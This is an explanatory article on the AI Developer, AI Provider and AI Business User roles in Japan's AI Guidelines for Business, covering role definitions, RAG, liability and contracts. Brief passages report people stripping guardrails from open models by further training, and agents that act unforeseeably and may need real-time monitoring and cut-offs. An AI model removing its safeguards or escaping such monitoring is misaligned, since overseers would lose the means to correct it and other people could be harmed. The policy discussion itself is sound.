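# AI Developer, AI Provider and AI Business User (AI開発者・AI提供者・AI利用者): the three roles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

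## The guidelines and their three definitions

The AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン) are the Japanese government's general guidance for organisations that work with artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued them in April 2024. They have no legal force. They begin with ten principles for everyone, including safety, privacy and transparency, and then divide their readers into three roles. Roughly, the AI Developer builds AI systems, the AI Provider turns them into services for others, and the AI Business User uses those services. Each role has its own part of the document, so a business needs to know which role or roles it holds to tell which advice applies.

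### Origins, versions and the choice of soft law

The guidelines replaced three older ones, whose dates METI official 飯野 (2024) gives in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*. MIC wrote the draft AI R&D Guidelines of July 2017, with principles for people developing AI, and the AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019, with principles for people using it. METI wrote the Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022 and gave companies action goals with invented examples of how to meet them. A firm that both built and used AI therefore had three texts from two ministries to consult. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel, called for guardrails while Japan promoted the "development, provision and use" of AI. The three roles of 2024 correspond to those three activities.

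In the preface to the current text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries explain why they chose soft law, meaning official guidance without legal force or penalties. They say that Japan is counting on AI to help with a shrinking workforce, that legislation lags behind the technology, and that rules with detailed obligations might hold back innovation. They settled on what they call a goal-based approach, in which the document sets the goals and each business decides how to meet them, with effort in proportion to the size and likelihood of the harm. The only sanction they mention is commercial, warning that a business may lose opportunities and find it hard to keep its value if the public considers its precautions inadequate.

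In a survey conducted in October and November 2025, 81% of responding companies knew of the guidelines and 46% used them, up from 79% and 40% a year earlier. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports these figures from ministry papers. The companies were members of the Japan Deep Learning Association and four other bodies, so the figures probably overstate how widely ordinary firms know and use the guidelines.

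The ministries treat the guidelines as a "living" document and have published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024, version 1.01 on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.2 was still current at the end of October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. An expert panel at MIC had just begun work on the next version, which the ministries hope to release in late March 2027. Version 1.2 was the first to define AI agents (systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a goal) and physical AI, such as robots. The panel's first draft for 2027 lists precautions for both and assigns those for agents to the same three roles.

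### The AI Act of 2025

Japan passed its first comprehensive AI statute, Act No. 53 of 2025 (the AI Act), a year after the guidelines appeared. The Act dates from 4 June 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. It mostly sets out what the state will do to promote AI. Of its 28 articles, only Article 7 really addresses companies, and none contains a penalty, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group pointed out in *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

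The Act does not distinguish between AI Developers, AI Providers and AI Business Users. All three belong to a single class, called "utilization business operator" in the official English of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Under Article 7, this class includes anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, and anyone else who intends to use AI in business. These operators are to try to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and must cooperate with national and local government measures. Universities and other research institutes form a separate class under Article 6. Article 16 provides for the state to research cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and then to give guidance and advice.

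Article 13 requires the national government to draw up guidelines. On 19 December 2025 the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body chaired by the Prime Minister, adopted a guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI (適正性指針 for short). It is easily confused with the AI Guidelines for Business, but the two are separate documents. The new guideline is addressed to the groups listed in the Act: national and local government, research institutes, utilization business operators and citizens. It too relies on voluntary effort. At a METI study group a month earlier, the opening speaker had described the AI Guidelines for Business as a complement that puts the Act's basic policy into practice, according to the minutes, 経済産業省's *第七回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025). The same speaker complained that the guidelines had grown far too long. One Asia Lawyers Group cautions companies against concluding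 that they need not act because the Act contains so little detail, since the two soft-law texts describe the conduct that the Act leaves unspecified.

The absence of penalties may not last. On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group put forward an outline for revising the Act. Providers of high-performance AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism would have to take safety measures and report to the state. Penalties would apply only to those who ignored reporting duties or orders, and the rules would cover overseas companies, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Nine days later the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill, which the government wants to finalise early and submit to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), took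 OpenAI and Anthropic to be the companies the government had in mind. Both companies train models and sell access to them, which would make them both AI Developers and AI Providers under the guidelines. "Provider" in the bill may not mean the same thing as "AI Provider" in the guidelines.

### The three definitions

The roles depend on the distinction between a model, a system and a service. Version 1.2 defines an AI model as the product of machine learning on training data, which takes in data and returns a prediction or other result. An AI system, such as a machine, a robot or a cloud system, contains a model and has some autonomy and a software element that can learn. An AI service is what the customer receives. It uses an AI system and includes human work, such as monitoring by staff and communication with the people concerned.

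The AI Developer (AI開発者) role covers “business operators who develop AI systems (including business operators who research AI)”. The listed tasks start with developing models and algorithms. The AI Developer collects data, buying it if necessary, prepares it, and trains and checks the model. It then builds a system that includes the model, the technical base it runs on, and the input and output functions. After release, its tasks include maintaining and improving the model through post-training, which adjusts the parameters of a model that has already been trained. The ministries name three purposes for post-training: adding knowledge of a particular field, adapting to changed circumstances, and alignment, which here means bringing the model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values.

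An AI Provider (AI提供者) builds an AI system into an application, a product, an existing system or a business process, and supplies the result as a service to AI Business Users “and, in some cases, non-business users”. It verifies the AI system, connects it to other systems, and supplies systems and services. It then either helps the customer run the system or runs the service itself. The ministries add that supplying a service may require communicating with a range of stakeholders.

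The third role, AI Business User (AI利用者), covers "business operators who use AI systems or AI services in their businesses". The Japanese term literally means "AI user"; the English name adds "business". An AI Business User's first task is to use the system properly, as the AI Provider intended. It also keeps the system working normally, operates it where necessary, and shares information with the AI Provider, for instance when the environment of use has changed. If the use might affect people outside the business, the AI Business User also has the task of trying to spare them unintended disadvantages and bring them as much benefit as possible. An employer that screens job applications with AI would be a clear example, because the screening affects applicants, who did not choose the tool.

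These definitions come from the official English edition, which the ministries label a provisional translation. The authoritative wording is in the Japanese edition, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026).

### The official flow chart

The ministries also place the roles along a sequence of work, most clearly in the slides they published with version 1.2, *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026). The chart starts with collecting training data and processing it into a form fit for building a model. The next steps are training the model and running trials to see whether it is useful. The model is then integrated into an AI system, which is checked for how it functions and what effect it may have on society. The next step is connecting the AI system with other systems, old or new. The chart also includes post-training, which is additional training to suit, for example, a specific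 use. The final steps are provision and use.

The chart splits here because an AI Provider can deliver the same technology in two ways. In the first, the AI Provider hands over an AI system and gives advice on running it, and the AI Business User both operates and uses the system. In the second, the AI Provider keeps and operates the system and offers the AI Business User a service. The AI Business User then only has to use the service properly.

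Two companies with the same role can have quite different work to do, because the role alone does not determine who operates the AI system. For example, a retailer that wants AI demand forecasts could install a supplier's system on its own servers or subscribe to forecasts through the supplier's website. In both cases, the retailer is an AI Business User and the supplier is an AI Provider. But the retailer does most of the day-to-day work of running an installed system, while the supplier runs the system behind a subscription.

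The steps simplify what happens in practice. The ministries note that the AI Developer does not carry out every part of building an AI system, and that actual cases vary.

### Who falls outside, and why public bodies do not

Two groups appear at the edges of the chart, but the guidelines are not addressed to them. The first is data providers, the specific companies and individuals who supply data for AI. Data can also come from sensors, other systems or members of the public, and the ministries chose to make the businesses that develop, provide or use AI responsible for the data they receive and hold. Selling pictures for training therefore does not by itself give a photo agency a role under the guidelines, while the AI Developer that buys the pictures does have one.

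Non-business users (業務外利用者), at the other end, include people who use AI outside business, such as someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Despite its English wording, the term also covers people who do not directly use AI for business but benefit from it or, in some cases, are harmed by it, such as the rejected job applicant. The guidelines assign no responsibilities to non-business users as a group, but they do cover what businesses should do for them. According to a footnote, people who ignore an AI Business User's instructions may come to harm.

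The exclusion makes sense in guidelines written for business, but it leaves gaps that other authorities have had to fill. Two government papers of 2024, a Cabinet Office interim report on intellectual property and a checklist on copyright from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, use the same three roles and add general users and rights holders. Rights holders are hard to leave out of a copyright dispute when their work was used as training data. The ministries note the difference in the Japanese edition of the guidelines.

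Public bodies, by contrast, are covered. The ministries apply the guidelines to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in the course of their operations, expressly including national and local government. They give no separate reason for this in the preface, but it fits the way the roles work. A city office that uses an AI system to answer residents' questions is doing what an AI Business User does, whether or not it makes a profit. The state also intends to be a large user of AI. Under Article 4 of the AI Act, the national government is to promote the active use of AI in its own administration.

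The ministries note that a public body acting as AI Provider or AI Business User might need a different approach from a private company's. Separate guidance already exists for both levels of government. A May 2025 guideline covers how national ministries buy and use generative AI, and a handbook for municipalities was revised in December 2025. Both draw on the AI Guidelines for Business.

### One business, several roles

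Each role attaches to an activity, so a company's role has to be determined separately for each of its AI activities. The ministries assume that the holder of a role is a business or a department within one, and they state that a single business may hold two or more roles, depending on how it uses AI. Suppose an insurer's data team trains a model to spot suspicious claims, its software division builds the model into a product for other insurers, and its own claims staff use the same product. The insurer is then an AI Developer, an AI Provider and an AI Business User, and all three role-specific parts of the guidelines apply to it.

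The ministries think that even a business with a single role should know the parts written for the others, because many matters also concern neighbouring roles. They also expect the roles to shift as new ways of building AI rearrange the value chain, the sequence of businesses from data and model to finished service and its use. While preparing version 1.2, they recorded a comment from some of their own advisers in the slides *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The comment said that the present division of actors might need review because it was unclear whether it still reflected what was happening in society. Version 1.2 nevertheless kept the three roles.

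## Deciding which role a business holds

Before version 1.2, the guidelines were inconsistent about where an AI Developer's work ends. They defined AI Developers as businesses that "develop AI systems", but in the flow chart on the next page the AI Developer's part ended at checking the model. Many companies fall between these two descriptions because they adapt a model that someone else has trained, or connect it to something, and so do part of the work of building a system. In February 2026, Sakuma, a committee member from the AI Governance Association, told MIC's expert committee that companies had often said they could not tell which role they held, according to the minutes of the meeting, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026).

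### Footnote 8

The ministries kept the definition and added a footnote to it, number 8 in the English text. The footnote uses the API (application programming interface), the set of rules by which one program sends requests to another, to distinguish AI Developers from AI Providers. AI Developers generally write the API specification, design the inputs and outputs, and set up the infrastructure that the model runs on. AI Providers generally design the user interface and connect the AI to existing business systems. The ministries therefore conclude that AI Developers are not responsible for every part of building an AI system. They add that cases vary in practice and that responsibilities may go beyond this list.

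The footnote therefore gives a default division of labour and allows exceptions, but the wording is still awkward. In the appendix to version 1.2, 総務省・経済産業省 describe the AI Developer as building the model and the AI Provider as building the AI system around it. That is hard to reconcile with a definition of AI Developers as the businesses that develop AI systems. A company will probably get a clearer answer by listing its tasks than by asking whether it "develops a system".

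### Whether the parameters change

The Japanese word 学習, which can mean either "training" or "learning", also caused confusion. Readers could not be sure whether the guidelines used it to include "in-context learning", where a model adapts its answer to examples or documents in its prompt.

Version 1.2 defines training as using data to determine or improve a model's parameters, the numbers that control how it turns an input into an output. Training includes the pre-training that produces a foundation model and any post-training. Inference means giving new data to a trained model and computing an output. The data include the user's prompt, sensor readings and any documents retrieved through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In-context learning is not training, despite its name, as the ministries' slides of March 2026 explicitly state.

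These definitions decide two of the most common cases. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it counts as training and belongs to the AI Developer. RAG leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is part of inference, and the ministries assign setting it up to the AI Provider. For example, a manufacturer that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its maintenance manuals becomes an AI Developer if it fine-tunes a model on the manuals, but not if it has an unchanged model search them.

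This test is easy to apply, because a company's engineers will normally know whether they have changed a model's parameters, but it is a poor guide to risk. A firm that fine-tunes a model to write politer emails is an AI Developer, while a firm that connects a model to a database of patient records is not necessarily one.

### The worked examples

A table in the appendix lists AI systems and the role of each company involved. In 2026 the ministries added several examples to cover companies that straddle two roles. The table identifies the companies only by letter, so the summary below uses descriptions instead.

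| Example | AI Developer | AI Provider | AI Business User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customer support agent, fine-tuned and sold by one vendor | Vendor's AI engine division | Vendor's product division | Customer's sales division |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on a manufacturer's own documents | Model company; manufacturer's solutions team | Manufacturer's solutions team | Manufacturer's IT department |
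| Sales forecasts delivered through an API | Model designer | Systems integrator | Retailer |
| AI service built with a code-generating AI | Maker of the coding tool | Maker of the coding tool; software firm | Software firm |
| AI agent built on an agent-building service | Model company | Operator of the building service; software firm | Software firm |

The vendor in the first example holds two roles because one division fine-tunes the model, while another designs the agent's workflow and user interface and connects the agent to the systems that hold customer records. The manufacturer in the second example holds all three roles, even though it doesn't sell the chatbot. Its solutions team fine-tunes another company's large language model and supplies the chatbot to colleagues. Supplying it to colleagues is enough to make the manufacturer an AI Provider. The company that trained the original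 model remains an AI Developer too, so a single chatbot can have two AI Developers.

Sakuma welcomed the ruling on fine-tuning but noted that the AI Developer role now covers companies ranging from those that build foundation models to those that only fine-tune them, and that companies that only fine-tune may lack the information to take some of the precautions expected of the role. Sakuma did not think the categories needed to change yet, but wanted future precautions to reflect these differences. Sakuma also asked for a flow chart that companies could use to work out their role from their activities.

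In the forecasting example, the systems integrator is the AI Provider because it puts the model into use inside a business system, as footnote 8 would suggest. It writes the code that calls the model through an API and builds the forecasts into the retailer's sales and stock systems. Calling a model through an API does not make a company an AI Developer. The model designer specifies what a request must contain (a shop, a product and a period) and what comes back (predicted sales and a measure of accuracy).

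The ministries also assign authentication, publication and day-to-day management of the API to the AI Provider. This fits large commercial APIs less well, since the model company usually issues the access keys and runs the servers itself. In the examples, companies that supply only a model through an API are still classed only as AI Developers. The maker of the coding tool is also an AI Provider because it designs and runs a finished service.

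A software firm that uses the coding tool is an AI Business User. In the ministries' example, it also becomes an AI Provider, because the product it builds with the tool is itself an AI service for others. If the firm had used the tool to write an ordinary payroll program, the definitions would make it only an AI Business User. The firm does not become an AI Developer, even though the ministries describe it as building its own AI system, which suggests that "developing AI systems" no longer has its apparent meaning. The same reasoning applies to the agent-building example, in which the software firm uses somebody else's service to design an agent, then offers it to its own customers and maintains it.

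### Who builds the RAG

Version 1.1 put advice on RAG in the AI Developer part of the appendix. The ministries later moved it to the AI Provider part because they regard introducing RAG as the AI Provider's job. They also deleted a passage that presented RAG as a remedy for bias, reasoning that RAG would hardly help if the database itself was biased.

Members of METI's committee found the new classification clear, but one pointed out that an AI Provider may order the RAG from an AI Developer and suggested a footnote for such cases (経済産業省, minutes of 5 March 2026). Footnote 8 allows for this arrangement but does not mention RAG. A week later, at a joint meeting of two MIC panels, a member named Nakagawa raised another complication. Quite a few companies want to build their own RAG, and some feel they have no choice because they do not fully trust their providers (総務省, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回)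 AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要*, 2026).

The minutes do not record a ruling on these companies. If the reasoning about the manufacturer's chatbot applies to them, a company that builds RAG for its own staff would be both an AI Provider and an AI Business User. The same question may soon arise inside government. Sudo, the chair of the joint meeting, said that about 180,000 national civil servants were to use a shared generative AI system called Gennai (源内), and that ministries were already studying how to build RAG and connect outside language models.

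### Alignment and guardrails

It was also unclear which role was responsible for alignment, and the ministries divided the task by method. The AI Developer is responsible for adjusting the model through fine-tuning or other post-training. For AI Providers, the ministries added advice on setting guardrails (limits placed around a model, such as a filter on its answers) and designing prompts safely. The appendix already gave AI Developers some advice of this kind, so AI Providers are not solely responsible for guardrails.

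A bank that wants its customer chatbot to refuse requests for investment tips could put the restriction in the chatbot's standing instructions and filter the answers, as an AI Provider would. Or it could train the model to refuse, which would make the bank an AI Developer as well. The same test applies to removing safeguards. At METI's February meeting, a member warned that people were removing the guardrails from open models by further training and then passing the altered models on. The member noted that a service provider can detect a malicious customer and cut off access, but an altered model keeps circulating without its safeguards. A business that removed safeguards in this way would be doing an AI Developer's task, even if it had built little else.

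### AI agents and the question of control

The rulings of 2026 assigned many tasks to the AI Provider. According to the minutes of 10 February 2026 from METI (経済産業省), a member of the ministry's committee had reservations about shifting too many tasks onto that role. The member expected AI Providers increasingly to accept models as they are as the models become more opaque, which would make it less clear how far an AI Provider should answer for a model it cannot inspect. The concern seems fair, because an AI Provider can control RAG and the running of an API but not a hidden flaw in the model.

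AI agents make the problem harder because they can take a series of actions after deployment. At MIC's February meeting, a member, Hayashi, asked how the guidelines would deal with agents that learn and optimise themselves in operation and behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Hayashi thought that periodic audits might be too slow and that such agents might need real-time technical monitoring and a way to cut them off.

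Fujimoto, an official from the secretariat, replied that the guidelines assume three roles in sequence. If the ministries applied the same sequence to agents, the AI Provider's role and responsibility could grow too large. Fujimoto said the ministries could either separate out operation within the existing roles or add a fourth role, perhaps called "AI operator" (AI運用者). At present the ministries assign operation to whoever owns the system. The owner is the AI Business User if it received the system itself, and the AI Provider if the Provider supplies only a service.

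The committee's chair, Hirano, agreed that the boundaries between the roles were blurring and said a review was unavoidable, but was wary of rebuilding the scheme. Hirano said that companies already work with the three roles and that the AI Act assumes them. The second point is weaker, because the Act puts all three roles in a single class.

For agents, control may be a better test than ownership. In METI's March meeting, a member proposed that when an agent works through several connected systems to complete a task, the ministries should examine which of the three roles could have controlled each decision, and at what point. In one of the appendix's new examples, an airline offers an agent that suggests destinations, checks for free seats and books flights through an outside reservation system. The airline is both AI Developer and AI Provider, the traveller is a non-business user, and the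 company behind the reservation system has no role. If the agent books the wrong flight, the cause could be the model, the workflow, the data from the reservation system or the traveller's instructions. The role labels do little to identify which, but asking who could have stopped the booking at each step might help.

In version 1.2, the ministries added a sentence acknowledging that roles "may shift due to value chain fluctuations" rather than adopting a control test. The sentence gives no rule for deciding when a role has shifted or who should then take over a task. The ministries ask businesses along the chain to work together on the overall quality of AI, and call for continued discussion among those concerned. At the joint meeting of 12 March, the last before publication, members and officials put off until the following year the questions of liability and agentic AI, in which several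 agents pursue a larger goal together.

Some companies may be unable to answer these questions because they do not know where AI is in use. Sakuma told the joint meeting that in a survey of the AI Governance Association's members, about 90% could not tell whether their outside partners and clients used AI. Only 47 of 115 companies gave valid answers, but companies outside an association devoted to AI governance are unlikely to be better informed.

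### A narrower line for intellectual property

Japan's Cabinet Office has drawn the boundaries differently in a voluntary code it is preparing on generative AI and intellectual property. The code applies to "generative AI developers" and "generative AI providers", who either follow its principles or explain why they do not. In the consultation draft of December 2025, the Cabinet Office described their work in terms very close to those of the AI Guidelines for Business, but counted a company as a developer only if it had supplied all or part of its system to the public.

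The Cabinet Office tightened this definition after the consultation and presented the changes on 18 August 2026, at the meeting recorded in 内閣府's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). Under the revised draft code, a business is a generative AI developer only if it has supplied the system to the public "in substance" (実質的に). A contractor that does development work for such a developer is in principle outside the definition, unless it has itself done so. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body for software companies, welcomed the change in a comment two days later, saying it greatly reduced the range of businesses covered.

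Purely internal use falls outside the code because the AI is not supplied to the public. But the Cabinet Office defines "the public" to include a large number of specified people, which might describe a big company's staff, so the code's express exception matters. As the lawyer 渡邉雅之 (2026) explains in the seminar slides *生成AI知財 プリンシプル・コード*, the exception covers AI specialised with the data of a single company or group and supplied only to that company or group, or to a limited circle it chooses. In one of the code's examples, the AI must generate its answers only from the client's data. 渡邉 advises being cautious about relying on the exception for ordinary RAG, where the underlying model also contributes to the answer.

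The same company can therefore get opposite results from the two documents. The manufacturer with the fine-tuned chatbot holds all three roles under the guidelines, but would probably be outside the code if its chatbot met the conditions for internal use. The two documents also treat contractors differently. In the guidelines' example of a factory that inspects its products with AI, the contractor that builds the model is the AI Developer, although it never deals with the public. These differences arise because the guidelines are meant to reach whoever does the work that creates or reduces a risk, while the code is meant to give rights holders and users someone to ask about training data.

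## What each role is asked to do and how responsibility is shared

The advice in the guidelines comes in two layers: the ten common principles, and a list of further items for each role.

### Ten principles and a table

The first principle, "human-centric", covers human rights and dignity, and includes not using AI to manipulate people's decisions or emotions. Safety means avoiding harm to life, body, mind and property, and keeping AI under human control where the risk makes that necessary. Fairness means trying to remove harmful discrimination, then judging whether any unavoidable bias is acceptable. The fourth and fifth principles are privacy protection and security. Transparency includes keeping logs and telling people that AI is in use and what its limits are. Accountability includes being able to trace data and decisions, and naming a person responsible. The last three principles, on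 education, fair competition and innovation, concern what a business does together with the rest of society.

The guidelines use stronger wording for some principles than for others. Businesses "should" respect human rights and avoid harm, it "is important" that they attend to the next five principles, and they are "expected" to attend to the last three.

The ministries set out the extra items for each role in a table, shortened here.

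| Principle | AI Developer (D) | AI Provider (P) | AI Business User (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Human-centric | – | – | – |
| 2 Safety | Proper training data; development that avoids harm; support for proper use | Measures against harm; support for proper use | Safe and proper use |
| 3 Fairness | Bias in data; bias in the model | Bias in the system's set-up and data | Bias in inputs and prompts |
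| 4 Privacy | Proper training data (repeated) | Protective mechanisms; response to violations | Care with personal data |
| 5 Security | Protective mechanisms; watch for new attacks | Protective mechanisms; handling of vulnerabilities | Security measures |
| 6 Transparency | Records for later checks; information for others | System documents; information for others | Information for others |
| 7 Accountability | Explanations to AI Providers; development documents | Explanations to AI Business Users; service agreements | Explanations to those concerned; compliance with agreements |
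| 8 Education | – | – | – |
| 9 Fair competition | – | – | – |
| 10 Innovation | Opportunities for innovation | – | – |

Each item has a code that combines the role's initial, the number of the principle and a Roman numeral, so D-3 i is the first fairness item for AI Developers. A dash means the ministries add nothing for that role, but the common principle still applies. For example, AI Business Users have no education item, but the ministries still expect them to train the staff who work with AI.

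### Why the items differ

AI Developers have twelve items (not counting the repeated one), AI Providers have eleven and AI Business Users have seven. The ministries justify the AI Developer's long list on the grounds that it can design and change the model directly, and so has a large effect on what the finished systems and services produce.

The ministries ask the AI Developer to collect training data lawfully, control access to it and use representative data sets. During development, it should test how the AI performs in both expected and unexpected conditions, and keep records of its work so that someone can check it later. Before adapting an existing model, it should look into that model's licence, training data and authenticity. It should also prepare documents that a third party could use to verify its work, although it need not disclose them all. The ministries accept that these aims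 can conflict, since too much attention to accuracy may harm privacy or fairness, and they leave the AI Developer to decide how to balance them.

The AI Provider's items concern how well a system fits its use. The provider is asked to check for bias in the outside services and reference material that the system draws on, and to evaluate the system's inputs and outputs regularly. It is also asked to consider whether the user interface arbitrarily restricts the customer's decisions. The AI Business User controls what it puts into the system and what it does with the result, so it is asked to provide accurate and fair inputs, take care with personal and confidential information, and understand how far it can trust an output.

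Companies that develop the most advanced systems can also consult the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The code covers risks such as models helping with weapons development or copying themselves. The ministries expect developers that follow the code to report on their compliance through a voluntary scheme run with the OECD. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, including nine Japanese companies.

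### Scope of use

A concept the ministries call the expected scope of use links the three lists. An AI Developer works out the range of uses in which its AI is safe and tells others what it is (D-6 ii). The AI Provider keeps its service within that range, checks whether its customers' circumstances differ from those the AI Developer expected, and sets its own precautions and terms (P-2 ii and P-7 ii). The AI Business User then follows the AI Provider's instructions and terms (U-2 i and U-7 ii).

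An AI Provider can permit a narrower range of uses than the AI Developer does. For example, an AI Developer might allow medical uses in general, while an AI Provider offers a service only for summarising doctors' notes. The guidelines ask a hospital that buys the service to use it only for those summaries, even if the underlying model could do more.

The AI Developer tells the AI Provider about foreseeable risks, failures, updates and measures against bias, and warns that the AI may perform worse in use than in testing. The AI Provider gives its customers similar information about the finished service.

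Under the transparency principle, an AI Provider tells the AI Developer what it will need explained, and an AI Business User tells both of them what it will need explained. If an AI Provider finds bias, the AI Guidelines for Business ask it to encourage the AI Developer to re-evaluate the parts of the model that may cause the bias (P-3 i). The appendix suggests that AI Business Users also report incidents, including warning signs, to the AI Provider or through it to the AI Developer.

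The other company is not obliged to respond well. The ministries do not generally expect businesses to disclose algorithms or source code, and they allow for trade secrets. A small AI Provider that can only "encourage" a large AI Developer may have little success.

### An example: screening job applications

The ministries' recruitment example involves a single corporate group, whose development department trains a model on past applications and hiring decisions for the group's recruiters. The items are easier to tell apart when the work is split between companies. Suppose company A trains a language model, company B builds a CV-screening service on it without changing its parameters, and employer C uses the service to rank job applicants. A is the AI Developer, B is the AI Provider and C is the AI Business User. B would also be an AI Developer if it fine-tuned the model.

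The Guidelines ask A to use lawfully collected, representative data (D-2 i and D-3 i). They also ask A to tell B what the model is safe for (D-6 ii) and what A has done about bias (D-7 i). A might say that it tested the model mainly on English text and that nobody should use the model to reject people automatically.

B's first job is to check whether CV screening in Japanese falls within that scope (P-2 ii). It then tests the service for bias (P-3 i), including bias from material it has added, such as profiles of successful employees. It should also look at the interface, because showing recruiters only the top 20 candidates in practice rules out the rest. B restricts access to the CVs (P-4 i), documents how the system processes them (P-6 i) and tells C about the service's limits and proper use (P-6 ii and P-7 i).

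C uses the service as B instructs (U-2 i) and watches for bias in its own prompts (U-3 i). A request for "people like our current managers" could bring back a bias that A and B had tried to remove. The appendix includes a real case of such bias: an IT company built a hiring tool that discriminated against women. Most of the CVs in its ten years of training data had come from men. The company tried to correct the tool but eventually abandoned it.

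The most demanding item for C is U-7 i, which applies when a business uses an AI output as a reference for evaluating a particular person or group. C is asked to tell the applicants that it uses AI, follow the recommended procedures for accuracy, fairness and transparency, and have a human make a reasonable judgement. That person should allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. C is also asked to give an explanation to any applicant who requests one. As far as is reasonable, it should set up a contact point for enquiries and work with B to answer them.

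The appendix is less strict about publishing a general policy on the use of AI. 総務省・経済産業省 do not necessarily ask for one where AI only helps a person think, or where a person genuinely makes the final decision, though they hope businesses will still publish one. C could not use this exception to avoid telling applicants, because U-7 i applies even when the AI's ranking is used only for reference.

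To keep human judgement from becoming a formality, the appendix also recommends deciding in advance which points a person should judge and making sure that person has the necessary knowledge. A recruiter who approves 400 rankings in an hour is unlikely to meet that standard. At METI's committee meeting in March 2026, a member warned against giving businesses the impression that any human involvement is enough to deal with a risk, according to the ministry's minutes.

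C may find it hard to explain a rejection, since it did not build the service and B did not train the model. The ministries expect an AI Business User to get help from its AI Provider, and the appendix advises the two to agree by contract on what the AI Provider may withhold. C would benefit from settling this before it buys the service, since B might otherwise treat the scoring method as a trade secret when an applicant asks about it.

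### Contracts and voluntary commitments

The guidelines set out what AI developers, AI providers and AI business users should do, but they do not settle who is liable if something goes wrong. Under item 7(4), part of the accountability principle, businesses should make clear who bears which responsibility "through contracts or social promises (voluntary commitments)". These arrangements can include non-business users, for example through the terms of a consumer service.

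METI published a contract checklist for this purpose in February 2025. Its 2018 contract guidelines were written for deals in which a vendor develops AI and a user commissions or licenses it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI say that many deals no longer fit this pattern, and they refer businesses to the checklist for newer kinds of contract. The official English names for the three types come from the ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026).

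- **General-purpose AI service usage:** an AI Business User takes a general-purpose service from an AI Provider.
- **Customization:** an AI Provider adds its own functions to another vendor's general-purpose service and tailors the result to a particular AI Business User.
- **New development:** an AI Business User works with an AI Developer or AI Provider on a system of its own.

If B adapted its screening service to C's needs, their contract would be of the second type.

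The appendix gives no formula for dividing risk, but 総務省・経済産業省 warn against making a company answer for risks it cannot control. If developer A had to pay for all harm from its model, it would be answering for how provider B designed the service and how business user C used it. The ministries think companies are most likely to be made to answer for such risks where the parties have unequal bargaining power. They also say that the developer of a very influential AI may have to answer for a wider range of risks. They recommend that the parties share new kinds of risk cooperatively and, in some cases, use insurance.

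Companies have found it difficult to turn the guidelines into contract terms. A member of METI's committee reported in March 2026 that the AI Quality Management Initiative had discussed with companies how to use the guidelines when agreeing on orders, but they had reached no clear conclusion. Another member said that the guidelines were too long and too difficult for AI Business Users, who outnumber the other two roles and know much less about AI. An employer like C may therefore be negotiating with a supplier that understands both the technology and the guidelines much better than it does.

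A contract between these companies also does not bind a rejected applicant who did not sign it. According to the appendix, an outsider may seek redress whatever the companies have agreed, and any business in the chain may then have to explain what it did.

### When someone is harmed

The guidelines do not assign legal liability, so a claim for damages falls under general civil law. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, produced by a study group of legal and technical experts, explains how that law might apply. METI published it on 9 April 2026, after about a month of public comment. It creates no new rules and does not bind the courts.

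The main provision is Article 709 of the Civil Code, under which a business may be liable if it could have foreseen the damage and negligently failed to avoid it. The Product Liability Act does not require negligence, but it covers only movable goods, so a robot that contains AI can be a defective product but software on its own cannot.

METI says that following the guidelines does not prove that a business took enough care, and departing from them does not prove negligence. But a business that analysed its risks in line with the guidelines could cite that analysis as evidence that an unusual accident was hard to foresee. Taking reasonable measures against known risks would also make a finding of negligence less likely. Companies therefore have a legal reason to follow the guidelines and keep records showing that they did.

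METI then divides AI by how people use it. In the official English, "assistive/supportive" AI helps a person who makes the final decision, and "dependable/substitutive" AI takes over all or part of the decision. The second name is awkward because the Japanese term, 依拠／代替型, refers to reliance on the AI, not to whether it is dependable. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) use the Japanese term in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”*.

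With assistive AI, a court would look at the final human decision, and using AI would in principle neither raise nor lower the standard of care. METI gives the example of a lorry driver who follows an AI's route down a road that is too narrow and damages a customer's goods. The driver is probably at fault, and the haulage company is then liable as employer. The AI supplier is probably not liable, because it had explained that drivers must check the road themselves. A supplier is more likely to be liable if it fails to explain the AI's limits, or if the user could not easily have foreseen or controlled the risk.

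AI counts as substitutive only if its supplier offers it as a replacement for human judgement and it meets two tests. It must provide a benefit that would be hard to get if a person made each decision, such as processing a very large volume of work. It must also be accurate and safe enough, which for now generally means at least as good as a reasonable person doing the same job. The user then has a duty to build a sound process around the AI and run it carefully, but does not have to catch every wrong output. METI derives this from Supreme Court rulings on cash machines, which considered how well the bank had set up and managed the whole system. Developers and providers face a higher standard than with assistive AI, because no person checks the output before it can cause harm.

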